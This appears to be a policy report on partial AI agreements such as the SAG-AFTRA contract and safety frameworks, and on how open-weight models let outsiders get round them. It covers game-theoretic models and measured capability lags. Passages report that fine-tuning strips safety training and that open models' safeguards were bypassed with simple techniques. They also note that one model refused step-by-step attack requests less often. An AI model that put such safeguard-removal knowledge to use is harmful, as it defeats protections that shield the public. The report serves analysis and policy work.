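# Partial AI agreements and open models: what happens when some actors do not sign

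## What is a partial agreement, and what do open models change?

A partial agreement is a set of rules accepted by only some of the actors capable of the activity it restricts. Unions, AI companies and industry groups have made several such agreements about artificial intelligence in recent years. The agreement does not stop anyone else from doing what its parties have given up. With AI, outsiders can often do so easily, because many capable models are free to download.

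A film studio might want an AI-generated shopkeeper in a two-minute scene. If the studio belongs to the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the large American studios and streamers, it works under a contract with the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. The two sides settled the current terms on 2 May, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026), and Screen Daily reported that 91.4% of the union members who voted approved them. The contract calls the shopkeeper a "Synthetic", an AI-made character that looks like a real performer but is not recognisable as any particular one. Before using a Synthetic, the studio has to notify the union and bargain with it. Under the terms in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the studio also has to show that the Synthetic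 brings "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica, which is an AI-made copy of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness. If the union disagrees, it can take the studio to arbitration. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the whole process takes roughly a month.

A producer who never signed the contract owes the union none of this. In October 2026 Kandinsky Lab, a Russian research group, released two video models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them for almost any purpose. According to *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), the faster version of the larger model makes a five-second full-HD clip, with speech and matching lip movements, in 381 seconds on an RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers. A two-minute scene needs 24 such clips, or about two and a half hours of computing if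 every clip is usable, but many will not be. Kévin Mendiboure's short film *Catacombs* took 3,229 AI generations and 242 hours of work, according to Dean's *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (2026). The producer can start today without anyone's consent, though the result may look worse than what a studio could buy, since Kandinsky Lab concedes that open models trail closed ones in clip length, resolution and synchronisation.

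In this example, the studio is a signatory and the producer is a non-signatory, or outsider. The producer is in the contract's coverage gap, meaning the actors, models, uses or places that an agreement's text does not cover. A signatory's own work can also be in a coverage gap. For example, if an AMPTP company makes a "micro-drama", a short serial for phone screens, a side agreement applies that omits many of the contract's normal terms.

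Leakage is narrower than activity in the gap. It is the share of the activity signatories give up that outsiders take up as a result. If the contract leads studios to drop 100 Synthetic roles, and unsigned producers create 30 because the studios dropped theirs, leakage is 30%. Roles those producers would have created anyway do not count. In December 2026 Zack London's *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a feature film with images made entirely by generative AI, opened in a Los Angeles cinema, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters*. To count it as leakage, one would have to show that it replaced something a studio held back from making.

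### Three kinds of agreement

Union contract clauses are agreements between employers and their workers. The employer promises to pay, give notice, bargain or ask for consent before using AI in certain ways. The union can enforce the promise through arbitration, and in the actors' case the damages may exceed what a human performer would have earned in the role. These promises have an end date, which for the actors' contract is 30 June 2030.

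AI companies usually make safety commitments by publishing a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or halts. Each company is mainly responsible for enforcing its own framework, although a few laws now require developers to publish one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes these frameworks as the most detailed voluntary risk management in use, but finds that they vary widely in scope, thresholds and enforceability. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments. *Beyond the binary*, by the European think tank CFG, points out that when Meta released its Llama 4 models for download in 2025, it published no assessment of them against its own framework, and that the framework did not require one.

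Industry codes set common rules for many firms. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, covers model documentation and copyright and, for the most advanced models, risk assessment, security and incident reporting. Signing is voluntary, but the code sets out ways to comply with the EU's AI Act, and regulators can enforce the Act against companies that refuse to sign. Other codes have no statute behind them and depend on their backers' reputations among colleagues and customers. In August 2026, for example, a group of actors, studio executives and technologists convened by the producer Kathleen Kennedy published a voluntary framework in favour of human-controlled AI in film. Rushfield (2026), a participant, described it in *First Look*.

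### What changes when anyone can download the model

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through a service that its developer controls. Open-weight models are often called "open source", but most of their developers do not release the training data or training code.

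Once the weights are out, the developer cannot recall them. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers publish, can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere. The developer of a closed model can switch off the service. OpenAI did this with its video model Sora 2 on 24 September 2026, according to Pinggy's *AI video generation*, a software vendor's market survey. A developer of open models still controls what it releases next. Alibaba stopped publishing the weights of its Wan video models after version 2.2, according to the same survey, but people who have the earlier versions keep them.

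The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. The Chinese company MiniMax explained the difference in *Any License Question Ask here!*, a public thread about its video model H3. MiniMax can enforce copyright rules and content controls on its own service, which it offers worldwide. It cannot do so once the weights leave its infrastructure, so the licence for the weights excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea unless a user there applies for permission. One commenter doubted that this would stop anybody from downloading H3, and predicted that "only companies will comply not to risk it". That seems about right, because a licence works on people who have something to lose and whom a court can find.

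Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open model. A closed service can check each request and output on its own servers, but those checks are not part of the weights. The weights do retain the model's training to refuse certain requests, but a user can undo much of that by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful examples is enough. Techniques meant to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Only one capable team has to do this work, because it can post the altered model for everyone else. In the H3 thread, the maker of an "uncensored" version of another video model was already asking whether the licence would allow one of H3.

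Leaving dangerous material out of the training data holds up better, since fine-tuning cannot easily bring back what a model never learned, though a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. None of this helps the actors' union, because the unsigned producer has no safeguard to remove. A safety framework restricts uses that developers train their models to refuse, but video models are made to generate convincing people. *Speed by Simplicity* (2026), for example, describes an open model built specifically for expressive faces and natural speech.

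The last property is price. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying it only requires a download. The largest models are also expensive to run, which is why Tse and colleagues think misuse of frontier open-weight models is mostly limited to well-resourced actors. Smaller models can run on consumer hardware. Kandinsky's larger video model normally needs 72.8 gibibytes of graphics memory, more than any consumer card has. Its developers got it to run on 16-gigabyte cards by keeping only two blocks of the network on the card at a time and streaming in the rest from the computer's ordinary memory. On a cheaper card, the RTX 5060 Ti, the faster version of the model then takes about twelve minutes to make a five-second clip at standard resolution.

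The same properties also bring benefits, and an agreement that discouraged open release would give up some of them. A hospital or law firm can run a model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone else. Researchers can check a developer's claims and examine the weights directly, which some research on how models work requires. Small companies can build on models they could not afford to train, which puts competitive pressure on the few firms that sell access to closed models. Speakers of languages that large developers neglect can adapt a model to their own use. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, has an interest in the matter because it publishes open-weight models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists much the same benefits. It adds that for models not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits may outweigh the extra risk of release.

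Model releases can also fall between open and closed. Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 model first to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### Who the outsiders are

Of all the actors outside an agreement, a developer has the widest reach, because one release can supply all the others. As CFG pointed out about safety commitments, one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. But such developers are few, and governments and customers know where to find them.

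A business that uses an outsider's model, such as the unsigned film producer, may never have trained one itself. Film unions have long kept their members from working for unsigned producers. SAG-AFTRA calls this Global Rule One, and in March 2023 it clarified how the rule applies to digital replicas. A producer who needs no performers has little reason to fear the rule. But the business has a name, a bank account and usually a distributor, so lawsuits and buyers can still reach it. A signatory that uses an outsider's model is still bound by its own promises. A studio that downloads Kandinsky has to bargain over a Synthetic just as it would with any other tool.

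Individuals who download a model are much harder to reach, because they are numerous and often anonymous, and most have nothing to bargain over. But one person with a gaming computer can make only a few films, and most people have neither the skill nor the wish to strip a model's safeguards. Individuals therefore matter more for harms that one person can cause than for harms that take many people.

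Unlike other outsiders, a former signatory leaves with everything it built or learned while it was inside. A studio can decline to renew when a contract runs out, and a developer can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes. When a signatory leaves, the remaining signatories also see that leaving is possible, and they may have to compete with it.

None of these outsiders strictly needs an open model. Sora 2 was closed, and OpenAI was not bound by the actors' contract when, according to TheWrap, the union's leaders told members that the company's "opt-out" approach to copyright threatened the industry's economic foundation. MiniMax sells access to H3 in the countries where its licence withholds the weights, so an unsigned producer in California can use the model through the company's website. Unlike an open model, however, a closed service has an operator whom a union can lobby, a studio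 can sue and a government can regulate, and whatever the operator then agrees to applies to all its users at once.

### What would count as failure

The claim that partial agreements fail because outsiders ignore them can be tested against three outcomes. First, norms may change, either because people who never signed come to treat the agreement's rules as ordinary decent practice or because signatories drift towards what the outsiders do. Second, activity may move outside the agreement, which is leakage in the sense above. Third, a legislature may impose on everyone what some had accepted voluntarily. California's SB 53, for instance, sets transparency requirements for the safety frameworks that AI companies had begun to write on their own. An agreement can do badly on one of these outcomes and well on another, for example by leaking heavily for three years and then becoming the model for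 a statute that closes the gap.

Whether a bad result counts as failure depends on the agreement's aim. SAG-AFTRA did not get a ban on Synthetics, which TheWrap considered impossible for any union to negotiate, and the studios refused even to pay into a union fund for each Synthetic role. The union got a procedure that it hopes is slow and uncertain enough to keep studios hiring people. A single film from an unsigned producer does not defeat that aim, but the agreement would fail if studio productions steadily lost audiences and budgets to such films.

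Safety commitments are less likely to succeed when the danger is that somebody uses a model to make a biological weapon. If a single outsider publishes an equally capable model without safeguards, everyone else's restraint may have done little more than delay the danger. The EU code, by contrast, can serve its purpose even if some developers don't sign. It exists to help companies comply with a law, so a developer that refuses to sign but complies in another way does not undermine that purpose.

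## When does theory predict that outsiders will undo an agreement?

Economists studied this problem in cartels and environmental treaties long before it arose in AI. When some producers agree to sell less to raise the price, or some countries agree to pollute less, outsiders benefit from the higher price or cleaner air without giving anything up. In the standard models, the group often survives, but it either stays small or is large and achieves little. Whether outsiders undo the agreement completely depends mainly on how much of the forgone activity they take up, and on whether the harm grows with the number of actors causing it or can be caused by just one.

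### Why members stay when outsiders earn more

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, modelled an industry of identical firms in which some form a cartel. The cartel picks the price that maximises its members' joint profit and holds back output to keep it there. The other firms take that price as given and produce as much as they like. An outsider always earns more than a member, because both sell at the same price and only the member is holding back.

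A member thinking of leaving can't simply compare its own profit with an outsider's, though. If it leaves, the cartel shrinks and the price falls. It has to compare what it earns now with what outsiders would earn once the cartel was one firm smaller. Write M(k) for each member's profit when the cartel has k members, and O(k) for each outsider's. The cartel is internally stable if no member gains by leaving:

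O(k − 1) ≤ M(k)

It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining:

M(k + 1) ≤ O(k)

A stable coalition meets both conditions. With a finite number of firms, at least one stable cartel always exists. The proof starts with a cartel of one firm, which outsiders join one at a time for as long as joining is profitable. Each new cartel is internally stable, because leaving would only reverse a move that had just been profitable. The process stops when no outsider wants to join or none are left. But if the firms are so many and so small that no single one affects the price, a firm loses nothing by leaving, and no cartel is stable.

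A stable cartel may still raise the price very little. In d'Aspremont and colleagues' numerical example, a stable cartel has three firms, however large the industry. In an industry of ten firms, their demand and cost curves imply that this cartel raises the price by about 2%, while a cartel of all ten would raise it by a third.

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studied treaties that no third party can enforce, and found that they improve little on having no treaty when many countries share the resource. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a version of Barrett's model with ten identical countries. Without a treaty, each country would cut its pollution by 40 units. If three of them sign one, each considers the benefit to the other two and cuts 120. A fourth country would earn 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so it stays out.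 The treaty raises total cuts from 400 units to 640, compared with 4,000 under full cooperation, and captures about 12% of the available gains. The three stay together without threats because, if one left, the other two would have fewer partners to consider and would cut less, which would hurt the country that left.

This deterrent is weak in a large treaty because one departure barely changes what the remaining members want to do. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that nearly all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from it are small. Barrett also distinguished breaking an agreement from never signing it. No country is obliged to sign, even if every signatory complies.

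### Ten firms and an open model

A small example, with payoffs of the kind Barrett used in 1998, can be extended to include open models. Suppose ten AI firms can each give up some harmful activity. A firm that does so loses 3.5, but each of the ten firms, including itself, gains 1, perhaps because the public is less angry at the industry.

A firm that showed restraint alone would gain 1 and lose 3.5, for a net loss of 2.5, so no firm does it alone. If all ten show restraint, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

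Now suppose that k firms form a coalition and do whatever is best for them jointly. Each member's restraint costs that member 3.5 and brings the coalition a total benefit of k. A coalition of three would gain only 3 from each member's restraint, less than the 3.5 it costs, so its members would abandon restraint. A coalition of four would gain 4, so its members would restrain themselves. Each member would then net 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, while each of the six outsiders would get 4 without restraining itself.

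This coalition passes both tests. If a member leaves, the remaining three give up restraint, and the leaver gets 0 instead of 0.5. If an outsider joins, it gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 instead of 4. A coalition of five fails because a member that left would still benefit from the other four's restraint and would get 4 instead of 1.5. Larger coalitions fail for the same reason, including the full ten, where a leaver would get 9 instead of 6.5. The industry as a whole therefore gets 26, instead of the 65 it would get if all ten showed restraint.

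Next, suppose that people outside the ten firms use open models to take up 40% of whatever a firm gives up. Each act of restraint is now worth 0.6 to every firm. With five members, each would get 5 × 0.6 = 3, which is less than the cost of 3.5. With six, each member gets 3.6 and nets 0.1, while each of the four firms outside gets 3.6. An agreement of six is stable because if one member leaves, the other five stop and everyone gets 0, and if a seventh firm joins, it gets 4.2 − 3.5 = 0.7 instead of 3.6. Full cooperation would now give each firm 6 − 3.5 = 2.5.

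At 70% leakage, each act is worth 0.3 to each firm. Even if all ten firms join, each gets 3 and gives up 3.5, so the best possible agreement leaves every member 0.5 worse off. Ten firms break even at 65% leakage.

| Leakage | Value of one act to each firm | Members needed | Each member nets | Each outside firm gets | Each firm nets if all ten join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
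| 20% | 0.8 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 6 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 9 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0.3 | none | – | – | −0.5 |

As leakage rises, the stable coalition grows, until leakage is so high that no coalition is stable. At 60% leakage, nine of the ten firms sign, but each gains only 0.1, and the agreement ends if any one of them leaves. This is Barrett's inverse relationship again, in which the agreement with the most signatories is the one with the least to gain. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of whether an agreement is working.

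### What the example leaves out

Real firms are unequal. If one firm had so much more to lose from a scandal that its own restraint was worth 4 to it instead of 1, it would hold back even if no other firm did. FAO notes that differences between countries make it easier to see who will join, but can also produce more than one stable group. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), states' incentive to join may be sensitive to the capability gap between the leading country and the next.

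The example, like the cartel model, also has a fixed number of firms. In practice, an agreement that makes something scarce may attract new suppliers. Open weights make that more likely by lowering the cost of entry.

Firms also deal with each other repeatedly, which ought to help. If all ten show restraint in every round, each gets 6.5 a round. A firm that cheats gets 9 once and then nothing, provided that the others respond by abandoning restraint for good. A firm does better by not cheating as long as it values the next round at 28% or more of the present one. But the other nine may not carry out the threat, because they would have to give up the 5.5 each that they could still get by continuing without the cheat. FAO likewise concludes, in its discussion of a repeated version of the treaty game, that harsh punishments aren't credible, because countries that can renegotiate after a breach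 will want to start cooperating again. When a coalition of four loses a member, the remaining three firms have no such temptation, since they would each lose 0.5 by continuing to show restraint.

Reputation can partly substitute for punishment. In simulations in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), press coverage sometimes led self-interested developers to make safe products. It failed to do so when the coverage was unreliable, or when safety or access to the media cost too much.

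The simplest addition is a penalty for staying out, such as a trade restriction. Without leakage, a firm that leaves a coalition of five or more saves 3.5 but loses the benefit of 1 from its own restraint, so a penalty of 2.5 is enough to keep it in. All ten firms would then stay, and each would be better off than under the four-firm coalition, including the six outsiders that received 4 without restraining themselves.

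### When outsiders share the danger

In the example, outsiders lose nothing by carrying on. Several recent models of competition between AI developers change this assumption. If going too fast can cause a catastrophe that also ruins the outsider, the outsider has its own reason to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk losing all future profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm could gain by changing course alone, but pacing development to match safety research is. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide what their unreleased models can do, because a firm that cheats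 can build up a lead before its rival responds.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result from a simplified model of its experiment. Starting safely and then responding to the other player was the only equilibrium strategy when the maximum private risk was 0.9, but unsafe play won at lower levels. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that two states may likewise prefer a pause if losing control of the technology would harm them more than winning the race would benefit them. By contrast, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) identifies conditions under which everyone accelerates even though everyone would prefer joint restraint. It lists the ease of copying model weights among the obstacles to verifying compliance. Much of the disagreement is about how much of the damage falls on whoever causes it. A lab that loses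 control of its own system could bear all of it, while a stranger who makes fake videos of a performer bears almost none.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one lab's restraint would achieve in a scenario with three labs. Each lab starts by spending half its computing power on making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan took from a published scenario for illustration. A common rule binding all three to a slower pace lowers the risk to 6%. If only one lab adopts that pace, the other two cut that share of their computing power from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Leakage is negative here, because outsiders respond to restraint with some restraint of their own. Gan shows that outsiders can instead speed up in response to a small slowdown if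 the commercial prize is worth less relative to the rest of what a lab stands to lose. In either case, a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace wouldn't hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

Gan also finds that openness could slow the race. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But the result requires complete and immediate publication, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals. The model also covers only the danger of labs losing control of what they build, not misuse by people who download it.

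### When one supplier is enough

So far, more restraint has always meant less harm. Some harms don't work that way. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that a public good, something everyone benefits from whether or not they paid for it, need not depend on the sum of people's contributions. For a weakest-link good, only the smallest contribution counts:

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

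Here xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is what everyone gets. A sea wall, for example, protects a town only up to the height of the wall's lowest stretch. Hirshleifer contrasts this with a best-shot good, where only the largest contribution counts, such as a vaccine that one laboratory develops for everybody.

Keeping a dangerous capability, such as making biological weapons, away from the public is a weakest-link problem because the least guarded model determines how well everyone is protected. Limiting the use of fake performers is closer to the additive case because each role a studio gives to a human provides a job, whatever other producers do.

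Free riding is mildest with weakest-link goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed this with human players and found the most free riding with best-shot goods. In the ten-firm example, suppose that every firm gets 10 if all ten show restraint and nothing otherwise. A firm that leaves the full agreement now goes from 6.5 to 0, so all ten stay without any penalty. But if an eleventh developer doesn't care about the harm, the ten each give up 3.5 by showing restraint and get nothing in return. Weakest-link goods therefore make a full agreement easier to keep, but the agreement is worthless if it leaves out anyone whose restraint is needed.

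Even in a group of well-meaning developers, one is likely to act when the others hold back. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers agents who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because the agent who most underestimates the harm can take it alone. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example.

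Suppose each of ten developers has a one-in-ten chance each year of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to publish. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If eight of them sign an agreement not to publish and keep to it, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The average wait for the first release rises from about a year and a half to a little over five years, but a release still happens eventually.

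These figures overstate the problem if developers share test results and talk to each other before they publish. The published version of the philosophers' argument, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes that agents should be more reluctant to act alone. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the philosophers themselves concede history doesn't clearly support this rule. This is a fair objection to a general rule of deferring to the group, since many useful things began with someone who ignored the majority, but it has less force where a mistake can't be undone, as with published weights.

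The value of the delay depends on how people use it and what happens when it ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that pauses while a follower six months behind carries on. The follower makes most of its progress by picking up the leader's discoveries. It has fewer left to pick up as it gets closer, so it takes 12 months to catch up. If the leader uses those 12 months for safety research, the chance of catastrophe in the model falls from 80% to 29%, almost as low as the 27% when both countries pause for a year.

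That result assumes that the danger ends as soon as the first country completes the transition to AI that surpasses human experts, for example because it can then protect everyone else. Under this assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries lowers the risk to 7%. If each country's programme instead remains dangerous until that country finishes, the same pause leaves the risk at 79%, because the follower's less careful development is still to come. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that anyone who thinks delay is enough has to believe that somebody will use the time to build a defence that also works against those who never slowed down.

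### When joining starts to pay

The cartel and treaty models assume that staying out always looks better as long as the others stay in. The opposing view is that membership can bring benefits that grow as more firms join. For example, insurers and distributors may demand the members' standard, or firms may expect lawmakers to copy it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats adopting safe practices as a stag hunt. In this game, each hunter prefers to hunt the stag if the others will too, but to catch a hare alone if they might not.

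The ten-firm example can include this too. Suppose there is no leakage and each member gains an extra 0.5 for every other member, because more buyers then ask for the shared standard. If four firms have joined, a fifth gets 4 by staying out and 5 − 3.5 + 2 = 3.5 by joining, so it stays out. If six have joined, a seventh gets 6 by staying out and 7 − 3.5 + 3 = 6.5 by joining, so it joins. The rest then follow, and each of the ten ends up with 11. But a coalition of three is also stable under the same rules, because its members net 0.5 each and a fourth firm does better outside. The industry could settle at three members or at ten, and the outcome may depend on who moves first and what the others expect.

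Getting from three members to six is the hard part, because the firms that join in between lose by joining early. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) analyses one solution, a platform that collects signatures and publishes the names only when there are enough of them. No firm has to be the only public signatory, though a higher threshold is harder to reach.

Buyers' demands can hold an agreement together even when outsiders take up most of the activity. At 70% leakage, the ten firms would each get 3 − 3.5 + 4.5 = 4, and none would want to leave. Most of that gain comes from customers who prefer members. The agreement would be stable, but it would hardly reduce the harm, because total harmful activity would fall by only 30% of what the firms give up.

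*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it. In some cases, minimum safety levels make the product safer and leave both firms better off, because each can count on the other's investment. Firms that would otherwise fear regulation may then want it. In other cases, a weak minimum imposed only on the specialist lets the general-purpose developer spend less on safety, and the finished product is less safe than it would have been with no rule.

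These mechanisms may bring in another developer or a film distributor, but they have little effect on individuals with no customers to lose.

### What to measure

For harms that add up, leakage is the first quantity to look for. A full agreement among N firms is worth having only if N × b × (1 − L) is greater than c, where b is the value to each firm of one act of restraint, L is leakage and c is the cost of restraint. In the example, leakage must be below 65%.

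The cost of entry helps determine how far leakage can rise. Even with free weights, an outsider may need computing power, skilled staff and a way to reach an audience. If those are expensive, outsiders may take up little of the activity at first and more as prices fall.

For harms that need only one supplier, the capability lag matters more, because it limits how long the leading developers can keep a capability from becoming widely available by holding back. A lag measured today may shrink later. In Gan's two-country model, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 after both countries have paused for two years, even though the gap between their AI systems hasn't changed. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed development could move faster.

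The last factor is the penalty for staying out, which includes fines, lost customers and legal risk. A firm will stay in a large coalition only if the penalty and any benefits of membership add up to at least c − b × (1 − L), which is 2.5 without leakage and 2.9 at 40% leakage. At 70% leakage, a penalty of 3.2 would be enough to hold all ten firms to a binding rule, but each would be 0.5 worse off than with no rule, because the penalty doesn't reach the people running open models.

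## How much can outsiders do with open models, and how soon?

In 2026, the best open-weight language models have mostly been two to seven months behind the best closed models on sale, depending on the skill and the method of measurement. They are further behind the best models that exist, because the leading companies don't sell everything they build. The lag is longer still for an outsider who has only a gaming computer.

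### Measuring the lag

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the leading model, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. A statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. For each day in the period, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score and counted back to the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

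"Not significantly better" is a generous standard for open models, because Epoch treated one as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the estimates it made from random resamples of the benchmark results. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. A rough calculation gives a similar lag, since Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a rise of 8 points takes about seven months.

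An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from October 2025, put the average lag since January 2023 at three months and the gap at about 7 points. Open models have therefore improved about as fast as the frontier but have not narrowed the gap overall.

The lag is shortest on the day an open model comes out and grows until the next one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

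Epoch gives two reasons its figure may be too low. The first is that the index includes only models with enough public test results, and companies keep some of their best models private. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The second is that a lag counted from a model's release date leaves out the time the company had the model to itself.

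The other reason is that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a large difference of this kind in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 scored 75% to GPT-5.5's 81% on a public test of fixing faults in real software, but 42% to GPT-5.5's 78% on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, also suspects that Chinese developers concentrate slightly more on benchmarks, but calls it naive to think that this explains their success.

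### What two governments found about hacking

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

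AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model even when new, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer than seven months. AISI gives these results less weight than the 70 tasks because it has few such simulations, and no one was defending the network.

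AISI estimates an overall lag of four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI found a similar lag for GLM-5.2, which had hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6 and overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before GLM-5.2.

The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. At these prices, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the cost of one with Opus 4.5. Low prices are also one reason American companies have adopted Chinese models.

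*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes also gave it 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never used one to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so those scores measure what the models can do, not what a customer could get from them.

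Averages can be misleading when an attacker needs only one success. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, someone who runs it 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single success. A real network would also have people and software watching for intruders.

By October, the leading open model for hacking was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That figure comes from a version of Epoch's index built from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. The figure doesn't show that the lag has grown since July, because AISI's earlier estimate used different tests.

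### What the models refuse to do

An open model a few months behind a closed one may be more useful to an attacker, because it refuses less. SaferAI, a non-profit, compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. Z.ai, which had signed an international safety pledge, published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

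CAISI's results are more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none that asked it to develop an attack step by step without stating a bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. The two comparisons are compatible if GLM-5.2's refusals depend mainly on how a request is worded.

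GLM-5.3 came with more protections, but they often failed when Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, tested them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked on the Claude models they tested. Closed models have weaknesses too, but their developers can fix them for every user at once. The Next Web reports that another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

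Users can strip an open model's safeguards, so tests run with those safeguards in place show only the minimum that users can get from the model. A high refusal rate mostly stops people who lack the skill to remove the safeguards or who use a copy hosted by someone else.

### How signatories' own products help outsiders

Outsiders stay so close partly because they can learn from the models they are trying to match. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs only an account, not the stronger model's weights, so a company that keeps its weights private but sells access can still pass on some of its model's abilities to developers outside an agreement.

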